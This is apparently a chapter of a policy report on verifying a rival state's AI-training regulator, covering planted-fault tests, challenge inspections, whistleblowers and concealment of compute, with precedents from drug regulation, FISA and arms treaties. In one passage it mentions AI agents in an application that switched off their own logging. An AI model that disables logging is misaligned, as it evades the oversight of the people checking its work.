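State B's regulator approved all 40 applications last year, so State A's inspectors have no refusal to examine. Even after reading ten files that show careful review, they might not know whether the regulator would refuse an application that it should. State A can try to infer this from the regulator's record, or it can arrange a test.

### What forty approvals show

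A regulator that rubber-stamps applications will approve 40 out of 40, but a genuine one may do the same if none of the 40 deserves refusal. If a genuine regulator would refuse 2% of applications on average, and the applications are independent, the chance of 40 approvals in a row is 0.98^40, or about 45%. If it would refuse 10%, the chance is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how much State A should change its mind:

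odds after = odds before × (chance of this record if the regulator rubber-stamps ÷ chance of it if the regulator is genuine)

The ratio in brackets is about 2 if a genuine regulator would refuse 2% of applications, and about 68 if it would refuse 10%. Suppose State A started with a 20% suspicion of rubber-stamping, which is odds of 1 to 4:

| Refusal rate of a genuine regulator | Chance of 40 approvals | Ratio | State A's suspicion afterwards |
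|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 82% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 2% | 45% | 2.2 | 36% |
| 5% | 13% | 7.8 | 66% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 68 | 94% |

The same record could leave State A slightly more suspicious or almost certain that its suspicion is right. State A doesn't know which row to use, because no country has licensed AI-driven successor training, so no refusal rate exists.

The calculation also overstates the evidence by treating the applications as independent. They came from perhaps five developers, and a developer that has learned what the regulator wants will probably meet its requirements every time. In the extreme case, the regulator would refuse either all of a developer's applications or none. If each developer has a 10% chance of being refused, the chance of no refusals is 0.9^5, or 59%, and the ratio drops from 68 to 1.7.

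### Why good regulators seldom refuse

Medicines regulators publish unusually full figures. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the EU, and the European Commission makes the final decision. According to EMA's *Key Figures in 2025*, the agency recommended 104 medicines for approval and gave negative opinions on seven. Companies withdrew another 20 applications before the agency gave an opinion, mostly because their data were too weak. Only 6% of opinions were negative, but about a fifth of applications failed when withdrawals are included.

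Companies that withdraw a drug application usually expect it to be refused. In *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures*, Hitsch and Seifert (2026) reviewed all 330 applications that companies withdrew between 2006 and 2024. EMA's committee did not support approval in 87% of cases, and companies gave the agency's evaluation as their reason in 72%. But 15% cited marketing strategy, and 16 applicants withdrew after a favourable opinion, so State A could not treat every withdrawal in State B as a refusal.

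The timing of withdrawals also helps show whether a regulator can refuse. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* (Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers, 2026) covers 31 withdrawn applications for new medicines. In 30 cases, the company withdrew after the agency had sent it questions. Ten of these companies had answered the last round of questions and had spent an average of 536 days in the process.

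Many weak plans never become applications, because a company can ask EMA which trials would convince it before paying for them, and drop the medicine if the answer is discouraging. EMA received 647 requests for scientific advice in 2025, compared with 105 applications.

State A can't use medicine regulators' refusal rates as a benchmark, because they vary too much. *Main Reasons for Registration Application Refusal* reports that Brazil's regulator refused half of the applications for generic and similar drugs in the period studied, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused between 9% and 18% of applications a year from 2009 to 2012. Brazil's regulator may have been stricter or received worse applications.

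The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a closer parallel to State B's regulator because it works in secret on national security matters and the applicant is the government. It has long had a reputation as a rubber stamp. The Washington Times (2018) reported that it had rejected only 21 applications in the roughly 40 years before 2017.

In 2025 the government filed 250 final applications that asked for electronic surveillance, and the court approved all of them, according to the Department of Justice (2026). But the government has to send the court a draft at least seven days before filing, and may change or withdraw it after hearing the judges' concerns. The court system's administrators count these drafts, including requests for physical searches. They reported that the court granted 157 of 257 drafts, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so it changed or refused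 39% of them.

Its judges have made this point for years. FISC's *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (2013) reported that 24.4% of matters over three months had involved substantive changes. MLex (2026) reported that Judge James Boasberg, responding to the charge that the court is a rubber stamp, put the share that needed modification at about 20%. A modification can be minor, and both figures come from the court itself, so critics need not accept them as proof of independence.

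If State B's regulator refused applications as rarely as this court fully denied drafts, it would have about a 63% chance of approving 40 in a row. At EMA's rate of negative opinions, the chance would be about 7%. But if a fifth of applications normally failed through refusal or withdrawal, as at EMA, the chance of 40 without a failure would be about one in 10,000.

State A should therefore check the regulator's numbered register of applications before drawing any conclusion from the approvals. Forty approvals are unremarkable if the register has 52 entries and developers withdrew the other twelve after hard questions from the regulator, but much more suspicious if the register has exactly 40 entries.

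### Decisions that cost something

State B can easily add questions and withdrawn entries to a register. A decision is stronger evidence if it burdens the developer or the government in a way that a rubber-stamping regulator would have wanted to avoid.

Suppose the regulator stops application 27 for a week to repeat a safety test, leaving the run's 20,000 chips idle at a cost of about $6.7 million. Suppose also, using invented rates, that a genuine regulator would order such a halt in three of every ten large runs and a rubber-stamping one would do so in one of every thirty. A single halt is then nine times as likely under a genuine regulator, and two halts in unrelated runs are 81 times as likely. This is why a few expensive decisions can outweigh a long list of approvals.

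State B could still stage some of them:

| Decision | How State B could stage it | What State A could check |
|---|---|---|
| A halt during training | Time it for planned maintenance, or compensate the developer | Maintenance schedules and state subsidies |
| A plan changed after questions | Have the developer put a fault in the first draft | Whether engineers had begun to build the first version |
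| A refusal | Refuse a project that nobody wanted | Money, staff and chips committed beforehand |
| A decision against a politically favoured company | Choose one of its minor projects | The project's place in the company's budget |
| A fine | Never collect it, or repay it through a government contract | Bank records and later contracts |

Appeals can help State A spot a staged refusal, because a company usually contests the loss of something valuable. Of the 16 refused applicants that Pennings and colleagues studied, twelve asked EMA to reconsider. EMA refused seven of them again, and the other five withdrew. The sample included only medicines that never won approval, but appeals can succeed. EMA gave a negative opinion on Rezurock, a treatment for a complication of transplants, in 2025 and reversed it in January 2026. Such a reversal is compatible with genuine review if the regulator publishes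 its reasons. If State B's developers never contest a refusal, State A should examine how much they wanted the refused projects.

Even real halts, fines and refusals are weak evidence if State B's government cares about only one run and lets its regulator be strict with the other 39. State A should therefore give most weight to decisions about the runs that State B's government most wanted to go ahead.

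### Planted applications

State A could also arrange for the regulator to receive an application it should refuse, and see whether it does. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested the licensing of radioactive materials this way several times, to find out whether terrorists could get a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shares the work of issuing these licences with regulators in most American states.

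*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes a test in which GAO investigators registered two companies that existed only on paper and sent almost identical applications to the NRC and to one state's regulator. Within ten days, examiners from both called to point out deficiencies. The NRC's examiner asked the company to promise to return its machines to its office between construction jobs. The company had no office, but the investigators faxed the promise anyway. The NRC approved the licence four days after the last correction. The state's examiner said she would visit the office before granting a licence, so GAO withdrew that application.

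The NRC's file would have contained questions, answers and a corrected application, which is much of what State A would hope to find in State B's records. Only the US state regulator had stopped the fake company, but its file would have shown just a withdrawn application.

The NRC suspended its licensing programme after GAO told it the result, and it now requires a site visit for every unknown applicant. In 2015 GAO tried again with three fictitious companies, each with an empty rented office. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that officials stopped two of them after site visits. The official in the third case accepted the investigators' assurances without examining key parts of the business, and GAO got the licence. White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, stressed that GAO had succeeded only once. But three attempts are too few to judge a regulator, because catching two fakes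 out of three is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%.

The NRC had no warning. According to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, GAO submitted the applications in the first half of 2015 and told the agency in October. GAO began another round in 2020 with five shell companies that had their own websites, and told the NRC in March 2022. Finding a weakness did not guarantee that the agency would fix it, since two of the three recommendations GAO made in 2016 were still open in March 2026.

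Anti-doping laboratories face such tests every year. *WADA External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS) and its new statistical framework* (Meija and Barroso, 2023) describes two kinds. Laboratories know that 15 of the samples they receive each year are tests, but not what those samples contain. Another five look exactly like athletes' samples and arrive from anti-doping organisations in the usual way. A laboratory needs satisfactory results to keep its accreditation.

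A test also needs a marking scheme strict enough to find errors. In one round in 2023, the laboratories reported 1,350 measurements, and WADA's method flagged none as seriously wrong. If the errors had followed a bell curve, about four should have crossed the limit for a serious error by chance. Meija and Barroso concluded that the method was too cautious about flagging errors. The laboratories' perfect score was therefore ambiguous for the same reason as State B's 40 approvals.

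Existing proposals for AI do not include testing a regulator this way. Scher's catalogue includes sting operations, but they target individuals: undercover agents would look for researchers willing to join a secret project, or chip owners willing to rent to one, much as police do in drug, terrorism and weapons cases. He ranks stings last among eight ways of dealing with covert projects. Wasil and colleagues list red-teaming exercises, in which a friendly team acts as the cheater, as a topic for further work on international verification.

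GAO's method would need some changes to work in State B. A fake company would fool nobody, because the regulator knows every developer with 20,000 chips. A real developer would have to submit the application, perhaps as follows:

1. A neutral body and the developer choose a fault to insert into a real application. It might report 50 trials where the evidence calls for 200, or describe limits on the AI agents that their own logs contradict.
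2. The neutral body seals a description of the fault and sends both governments a hash of it. It sends a hash every month, usually of a blank note, so that the hash doesn't give the test away.
3. The regulator reviews the application as usual.
4. The neutral body reveals the fault before training can start, and the developer submits the correct version for a proper decision.

Suppose the neutral body runs four tests a year, and a genuine regulator notices each fault 70% of the time. It would miss all four less than 1% of the time, whereas a rubber-stamping regulator that suspected nothing would always miss them. Four misses would therefore be more than 120 times as likely from a rubber-stamping regulator as from a genuine one. Four tests can be more informative than 40 ordinary approvals because State A knows what the regulator should have found. A regulator could also catch every planted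 fault by rejecting everything, so the ordinary applications serve as a control.

### One file, several regulators

Planted faults have to be fairly clear, or the two states will argue about whether the regulator should have noticed them. For harder cases, several national regulators could judge the same file.

GAO ran a similar test on the private boards that approve research on human subjects in the United States. *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes how GAO investigators made up a risky medical device and asked for approval to test it on people. One board approved the proposal and recorded that the device was "probably very safe", without checking the investigators' false claim that the FDA had already cleared it. Two other boards rejected the same proposal because of safety concerns, which made it hard to defend the approval as a reasonable difference of opinion.

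The federal health department also approved paperwork from the fictitious device company. Its officials told GAO they did not check whether the information in such applications was true.

National regulators, including State A's, could do the exercise openly, with an invented developer or an obsolete model, so that no state had to show its rivals a real application. They must all receive the same file, since they might otherwise disagree simply because they saw different evidence. For the same reason, *New drug submissions in Canada*, which looked up how the FDA and EMA had treated drugs that Canada rejected or that companies withdrew there, also compared the information that companies had given each regulator.

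Honest regulators disagree quite often. The FDA and EMA differed in 17% of 131 decisions about whether companies had to study new medicines in children, according to *Mandatory requirements for pediatric drug development in the EU and the US*. Even regulators that reach the same decision can have different reasons. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined cancer drugs that other agencies approved after the FDA. In 19 of 28 cases, the EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed in at least one part of the analysis. Australia's regulator fully matched the FDA in only five of 18 cases. If State B's analysis matched another regulator's in every detail, State A might reasonably ask whether it had been copied.

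At a disagreement rate of 17%, State A and State B would disagree on about two files in every twelve, so a single disagreement would mean little. The direction of the disagreements is more useful. Suppose they disagree on seven files over several years, and State B is always the one that approves. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the chance of State B approving all seven would be one in 128. State B might still have a genuine regulator that tolerates more risk, so State A would have to read that regulator's reasons and see whether it had noticed the problems that led others to refuse.

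### Consent, recognition and the national interest

Congress can authorise GAO to deceive an American agency, but State A has no such authority in State B. If State A's agents sent a false application without permission, State B could prosecute them for fraud and accuse State A of espionage. Even domestic tests provoke anger. The board that approved GAO's device later discovered the deception and said it broke federal and state law, according to CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation*.

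State B would therefore have to agree to the tests in advance without knowing their dates. It may hesitate, because failing a test can have serious consequences. *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) reports that the FDA found several violations in the board's approval of the fake study. The board agreed to stop reviewing new studies under the FDA's rules and to halt new enrolment in existing ones. State B would be more likely to consent if a first failure led to training and more tests, and only repeated failures led to penalties.

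The regulator may also recognise the tests. A planted application can look odd if nobody has reserved chips for the run, so it is better to insert a fault into a real application. But the developer has to know about the test, and it may be tempted to hint to the regulator that one is under way, because it depends on the regulator for permission to train. WADA's disguised samples have a similar weakness, because a corrupt anti-doping organisation could tell the laboratory which ones they were.

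If a rubber-stamping regulator recognised half of the planted applications and rejected those, it would catch two of four on average, while the genuine regulator would catch 2.8. State A would need many years of results to tell them apart. To make the tests harder to recognise, State A could vary the developer, the type of fault and the timing, and ask after each test who had known about it.

Even if the regulator doesn't recognise the test, passing it shows only that reviewers can find a fault and reject the application. The Moscow laboratory was also competent, but it was still dishonest. State B loses nothing when its regulator refuses a test application, because the developer then submits the correct version and gets its run. The regulator might behave differently if refusal meant that a rival state would have the better model for a year.

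A more demanding test would put the fault in the most important application from State B's favourite company, without telling ministers. If a minister then ordered the regulator to approve the application, interviews with the reviewers might reveal the order. But State B would have to let a neutral body deceive its ministers about a project of national importance, and few governments would agree to that. State A is more likely to learn about the regulator's independence from a real dispute, in which the government wanted a training run to go ahead and the regulator delayed or refused it, though it might have to wait years for one.

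## Challenge rights when the evidence does not add up

Routine inspections follow a plan that both states agreed in advance. Between visits, State A may learn something that does not fit State B's declarations, such as a satellite photograph of new power lines running to a warehouse or an engineer's report of a forty-first run. A challenge inspection would let State A demand access at short notice to a place it chooses, including one that State B never declared.

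*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes such inspections for facilities suspected of exceeding a limit on computing. State A needs a wider right, because evidence of a secret run or an ignored refusal may be at the developer's or the regulator's offices.

### Who can stop an inspection

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but it must supply the information behind its concern. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither state in the dispute may take part in the decision.

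The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires the accusing state to win approval for an inspection. At least 30 of the 51 council members must vote for it within 96 hours of the request, so 22 can block it by abstaining. The request may rest on the treaty's own sensor network or on a state's technical means, such as satellites, but not on a spy's report. Nobody has requested an inspection, because the treaty is not in force. It still needs ratification by several states, including the US and China.

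*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires consensus on a council whose first members would be the US and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of itself, so State A could do little more than ask State B for one. The two powers might refuse to sign anything stronger, and under the draft they would also be expected to rely on their own intelligence services.

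The chemical treaty's rule would suit State A better. Because there are only two main parties, a small neutral panel could replace the council. The panel could stop an abusive request but could not demand proof beforehand. Scher suggests a different safeguard, a search warrant approved by an international judge who is appointed with the host's consent.

### What the host can withhold, and what follows refusal

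Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may not refuse a challenge inspection. The inspected state can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets, but must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. The accusing state may propose an observer. If the inspected state rejects the observer, the inspectors record this in their report.

National law can weaken even a clear duty. When the US Congress put the convention into effect in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

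A state that refuses a challenge inspection can also decide to leave the treaty, as North Korea did in 1993. On 9 February IAEA head Hans Blix formally requested a "special inspection" of two suspected nuclear waste stores. North Korea refused, calling them military sites unconnected with its nuclear programme. On 25 February the agency's board, which had seen American satellite photographs of the sites, gave the country a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN Security Council urged it to reconsider but imposed no penalty.

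North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect. A 1994 deal with the US froze its reactors but put off the disputed inspection, which never took place. North Korea withdrew in 2003, though many states do not recognise the withdrawal (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). It tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

The request was still useful, because other governments learned from the refusal within weeks that something was wrong, though not what it was. Iraq, as described earlier, obstructed inspectors even after suspending its weapons programmes. State A and State B should therefore agree in advance that refusing access is a violation in itself, whatever the site contains. Baker and colleagues mention this option. The penalty could be automatic and limited. For example, State B's regulator might have to suspend all approvals for the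 developer concerned until inspectors get in.

### A right that nobody uses

The chemical treaty took effect in 1997. No state had ever used its challenge right by the time Scher wrote in 2026.

Governments have several reasons to hesitate before challenging another state. A challenge is a public accusation, and the accused state may respond with one of its own. The request may reveal how the accuser got its information. If inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, a guilty state can claim that they cleared it.

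States have instead used a milder procedure in the same article, which requires a member to answer questions about its compliance within ten days. In October 2021, 45 states used it to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied in time, mostly with questions of its own. The states called the answer inadequate, but none requested an inspection.

No one requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 either, when the US, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have. Russia could not have vetoed the request, although Syria might have obstructed the inspectors.

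An unused right may still deter cheating. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) says that the authority to hold challenge inspections has been crucial to the chemical weapons treaty's effectiveness. This is hard to test, since an absence of challenges could mean that states comply or that nobody dares to accuse them. The right did not deter Syria, which used chemical weapons after joining the treaty, according to investigators from the treaty's organisation.

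Deterrence depends on whether State B expects State A to use its challenge right. Suppose State B sees a 5% chance of a challenge and an 80% chance that inspectors would then find a secret training run. It would put its risk of being caught this way at only 4%, however strong the right is on paper. Each year without a challenge would probably lower that estimate further.

Regular use could prevent this. During the Cold War, Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and other intelligence, as Belfield recounts. But in 1986 the Soviet Union, the US, Canada and almost all European states agreed in Stockholm to allow inspections of military activities on demand, with no right of refusal. Inspectors could enter within 36 hours of the request and stay for 48 hours, and no state had to accept more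 than three inspections a year. The US carried out the first in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk, and inspections became routine.

State A and State B could each have the right to, say, four challenge inspections a year without giving a reason, and each would be expected to use all four. An inspection that found nothing would then not embarrass either state, and State A could include a site it suspected among the others.

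### Fourteen days, or a day and a half

Treaty timetables suit factories and test sites, which are hard to move, but a training run can end before inspectors arrive. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100-equivalents can complete a 1e25 FLOP run in about 14.5 days. All 200,000 of State B's chips could finish it in about 35 hours.

The chemical treaty requires at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), written for American companies, gives the maximum times after that. Inspectors must reach the site within 24 to 36 hours of arriving in the country. They can start work 27 to 108 hours after arrival, depending on the type of facility and on how long the two sides argue about its boundary. The table compares these limits with State B's run, assuming State A makes its request when training begins.

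| Procedure | Longest permitted wait | Progress of the 14.5-day run | Progress of the 35-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence agreement, once the council has decided | 24 hours | 7% | 69% |
| Chemical treaty, fastest case | 39 hours | 11% | Finished |
| Chemical treaty, slowest case | 120 hours | 35% | Finished |
| Test-ban treaty, until inspectors reach the country | 6 days | 41% | Finished |
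| IAEA in North Korea, from request to deadline | 44 days | Finished | Finished |

These figures make the treaties look better than they would be in practice, because State A would rarely become suspicious on the first day and might ask for an explanation before issuing a challenge. The chemical treaty allows ten days for a reply, which would use up most of the two-week run. The draft superintelligence agreement allows five days, which is still far too long for the 35-hour run.

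The 35-hour run is an extreme case, because State B would have to stop every other job on its declared chips, and customers would notice. At the other extreme, any of these timetables would be fast enough to catch the year-long run on 800 hidden chips, if State A ever learned of it.

If the records survive, inspectors can also establish what happened during a run that has already ended. The agreement should require State B to stop deleting job logs, power readings and model snapshots at the site within an hour of a challenge, and to send State A hashes of them. This would cost almost nothing. At a secret site the logs may be false or missing, but the chips would still be there, because 20,000 chips fill about 2,500 servers, which are hard to remove in two days without anyone seeing the lorries.

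The chemical treaty has the host monitor vehicles leaving the site while the inspectors are on their way, and the draft agreement also lets officials search people and vehicles. But a model is much easier to remove, because one terabyte can leave through a 100-gigabit-per-second cable in 80 seconds. Preserving records would help State A prove a violation but would not contain the resulting model.

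Training would continue while the two sides argue unless State B had to halt it. Pausing 20,000 chips for five days would waste about $4.8 million at $2 per chip-hour, a modest cost if the run is dangerous. In a race, the lost time matters more than the money. The draft agreement permits up to 20 challenge inspections a year in one country, and if each brought a five-day halt, State A could keep State B's best cluster idle for 100 days a year. State B should therefore have to preserve records after every challenge, but pause training only if the neutral panel finds, within 12 hours, that the evidence justifies it.

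### Where suspicion comes from

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. Whistleblowers are particularly valuable to State A because they may know about things that leave no physical trace, such as a minister's phone call to the regulator.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays people who report violations between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects. Scher puts the total paid since 2010 at over $2 billion. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. The bank settled for $415 million, and the informants received $83 million, a fifth of the settlement.

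State A would collect no penalty from a developer in State B, so the two governments would need to finance rewards jointly, which they may not want to do. The draft agreement leaves payments out, noting that states might regard them as paying citizens to betray their country. It instead offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, cancels any contract that forbids them to speak, and treats retaliation as a violation. Scher and Thiergart add that reporting channels would have to withstand intense state surveillance. To discourage false reports, Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can independently confirm the allegation.

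AI-driven training reduces the number of possible witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4. If each independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. For the twelve researchers imagined earlier for application 27, it would be about 11%. State B would also choose the twelve carefully. Data-centre builders, technicians and suppliers would still know something, but perhaps not that the regulator had never approved the run. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training the AI systems that do the engineering to report violations. People could remove that behaviour, but they would then be witnesses too.

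National technical means, a state's own satellites and other intelligence tools, do not depend on anyone in State B coming forward. Arms treaties from the 1970s to New START forbade each side to interfere with the other's use of these tools. The draft agreement adopts this rule and also bans deliberate concealment. That ban would let State A object to camouflage over a building without knowing what was inside.

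According to the draft's notes, intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, might find those with 1,000, and would probably struggle to find those with fewer than 100. Wasil and colleagues describe how a state might hide larger sites, such as by building underground, releasing the heat into a lake or putting the chips beside a power station. Customs and bank records may reveal chip purchases, unless the buyer uses shell companies or the chips are made domestically.

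A surprisingly capable model can also raise suspicion. Suppose State B's developer has approval for only 1e25 FLOP of training, but its new model matches one that needed 1e27 FLOP a year earlier. If the developer stayed within its limit, better methods must have cut the compute needed a hundredfold. The estimates cited earlier put the normal yearly reduction between threefold and sixtyfold, so State A would have reason to ask for the training record. If the older model had needed only 2e26 FLOP, the reduction would be twentyfold, which is within the normal range, and State A could conclude nothing from it.

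Scher proposes looking for such gains under a ban on frontier research, where any large improvement would be suspicious. Gains are weaker evidence when approved training continues, because everyone expects progress. Scher and Thiergart also point out that it is harder to monitor the abilities of models that a company keeps secret and uses only internally.

### Using intelligence without exposing its source

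A convincing challenge can endanger the person who supplied the evidence. If only twelve people knew about a training run and State A names the building and the date, State B's security service has a short list of suspects. A satellite photograph is less dangerous to share, but it still shows a rival how much detail the satellite can capture.

The IAEA's case against North Korea would have been weaker if the US had kept its photographs secret. Baker and colleagues observe that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than by its own efforts. Other states then have to trust a government that may have its own reasons for making an accusation.

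The draft agreement does not fully resolve this. It promises to protect secrets and the identities of whistleblowers, but also requires the central technical body to give the US and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, the second provision would send an American tip about a Chinese laboratory to Beijing.

State A could submit its evidence only to the neutral panel, which would tell State B that the request had a proper basis without revealing the evidence. This would work only if State B trusted the panel's judgment and State A trusted its members not to leak. State A could also look for a second source that it is willing to reveal, such as a commercial satellite photograph of the same building, but a two-week training run may end before it finds one.

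Challenges that need no stated reason would offer the best protection. State A could inspect the suspected site and three it did not suspect in the same week, so State B would not know which visit mattered. However, these inspections would use State A's whole allowance for the year.

### Challenging a decision

So far State A has wanted to know whether something happened at a site. It may also doubt a decision that State B has declared openly. For example, the regulator may have accepted 50 clean trials as proof that the AI agents in application 27 no longer switched off their logging. Inspecting the data centre could not show whether the regulator had made a genuine judgement.

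Arms treaties offer no close model, because they rarely require a state to justify an official's judgement. The nearest is the clarification procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention, though it addresses whether a state broke the treaty rather than whether its officials had good reasons for a decision. The accused state must supply information and explain how it resolves the concern. If the accuser is still dissatisfied, the Convention's Executive Council can have experts examine the evidence and report the facts. After 60 days without a resolution, the accuser can request a special session of all the members.

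Environmental law comes closer. Under the UN's 1991 Espoo Convention, a state can dispute its neighbour's view that a project will not cause significant harm across the border. Each side names one expert, and those two choose a third. Romania used this procedure in 2004 over a canal that Ukraine was building in the Danube delta. The experts agreed with Romania in July 2006, almost two years later, when ships were already using the canal.

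Trade law suggests a test for such experts. In a 2008 ruling on hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said that a panel should decide whether coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence support a government's risk assessment, not whether the assessment is correct. That case concerned a regulator accused of being too strict, but the same test would work for one accused of being too lenient.

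For application 27, the procedure could go like this:

1. Within five days, State B's regulator opens the file to which it committed and explains in writing why 50 trials were enough.
2. If State A is not satisfied, two reviewers from each state spend up to two weeks re-examining the disputed evidence together and repeating the test in the neutral data centre.
3. If they disagree, three experts have three weeks to decide whether the regulator considered the early failures and whether its reasons support the approval.

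The experts could find that 50 trials were too few to show that the repair had worked, and that nobody at the regulator had noticed. They would not have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. If they upheld the challenge, the regulator would have to decide again with different reviewers. The experts could not refuse the run themselves, because the agreement leaves that decision to national regulators.

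The whole procedure takes 40 days and the run takes 51, so State A should be able to object before training starts. Approvals could take effect ten days after State B declares them, and training would stay on hold if State A challenged one in that time. The developer could use its chips for other work while it waited. These pre-training challenges would need a strict limit, perhaps four a year, or State A could delay all 40 runs.

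Joint re-examination is the most useful step, because reviewers who must defend their analysis to well-informed colleagues cannot rely on a polished file. A panel that reads only documents might accept a coherent analysis written after a minister had made the decision, in which case State A would still need a witness.

### Harassment and spying

State A could misuse these rights by timing its challenges to delay a rival's most important training run, or by repeatedly sending inspectors to the developer whose methods it most wants to learn.

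The Chemical Weapons Convention guards against abuse of challenge inspections in several ways. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows only inspectors specially chosen for this work to take part and requires them to be no more intrusive than necessary. American rules limit each inspection to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. After an inspection, the convention's council considers whether the accuser abused its right and whether it should pay some of the costs. The test-ban treaty would also let its council suspend an abusive accuser's right to request inspections.

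The penalties should apply only to challenges made in bad faith. If one in five of State A's honest suspicions were correct, its inspectors would find nothing on four visits out of five, and if State A had to pay for each of those visits, it might stop making challenges. To identify bad faith, a panel could look for a pattern, such as challenges that always come just before the same developer finishes a model.

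Annual limits on challenge inspections are simpler because nobody has to judge the challenging state's motives. They should apply to each developer as well as to the whole country, since 20 inspections that would be tolerable spread across State B would be too disruptive at one company.

### When the doubt remains

Many challenges will end without a clear answer. For example, the logs for one week may be missing, and the engineer who could explain them may have left the company. State A needs responses between doing nothing and leaving the agreement.

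Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. State A could then inspect the doubtful site or developer more intensively, for example by sampling more chips and interviewing more staff. If that fails, the two states could allow methods they normally forbid, such as letting foreign inspectors read the developer's code. Baker and colleagues also propose partial penalties for ambiguous findings. Without such penalties, a state could commit a serious violation in small steps, each too uncertain to punish.

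As a partial penalty, State A might refuse to recognise the doubtful approval until State B's regulator has repeated its review. It could also give State B's inspectors less access within its own territory, or pursue trade exclusion where it has the leverage. The draft superintelligence agreement goes much further, listing sanctions, the surrender of chips and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. It aims to stop a technology that its drafters believe could cause human extinction. Force would be far out of proportion to a missing week of logs, and between nuclear powers it could cause a catastrophe.

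State A could suspend its own obligations. International law lets one party to a bilateral treaty suspend or end it after the other commits a serious breach, but an unresolved doubt does not prove a breach. The agreement should specify which obligations a dissatisfied state may suspend and for how long. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep to the warhead limits, but the US could no longer send inspectors to check. To avoid losing inspections in the same way, State A should suspend limits on its own developers first.

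The last resort is withdrawal, which most arms treaties allow only after notice. Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement that limits the size of training runs, partly because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. That notice period would let signatories respond if a state outside the agreement began to catch up. The draft superintelligence agreement requires 12 months, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. Neither the US nor China seems likely to accept that.

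Even in a 120-day notice period, State B's 200,000 chips could do about 8.3e26 FLOP of training, enough for 83 runs at the review threshold. State B's duty to submit runs for approval and admit inspectors would therefore have to continue until the last day of the period. If State B shut the inspectors out when it gave notice, State A would have to assume that the training had already begun.
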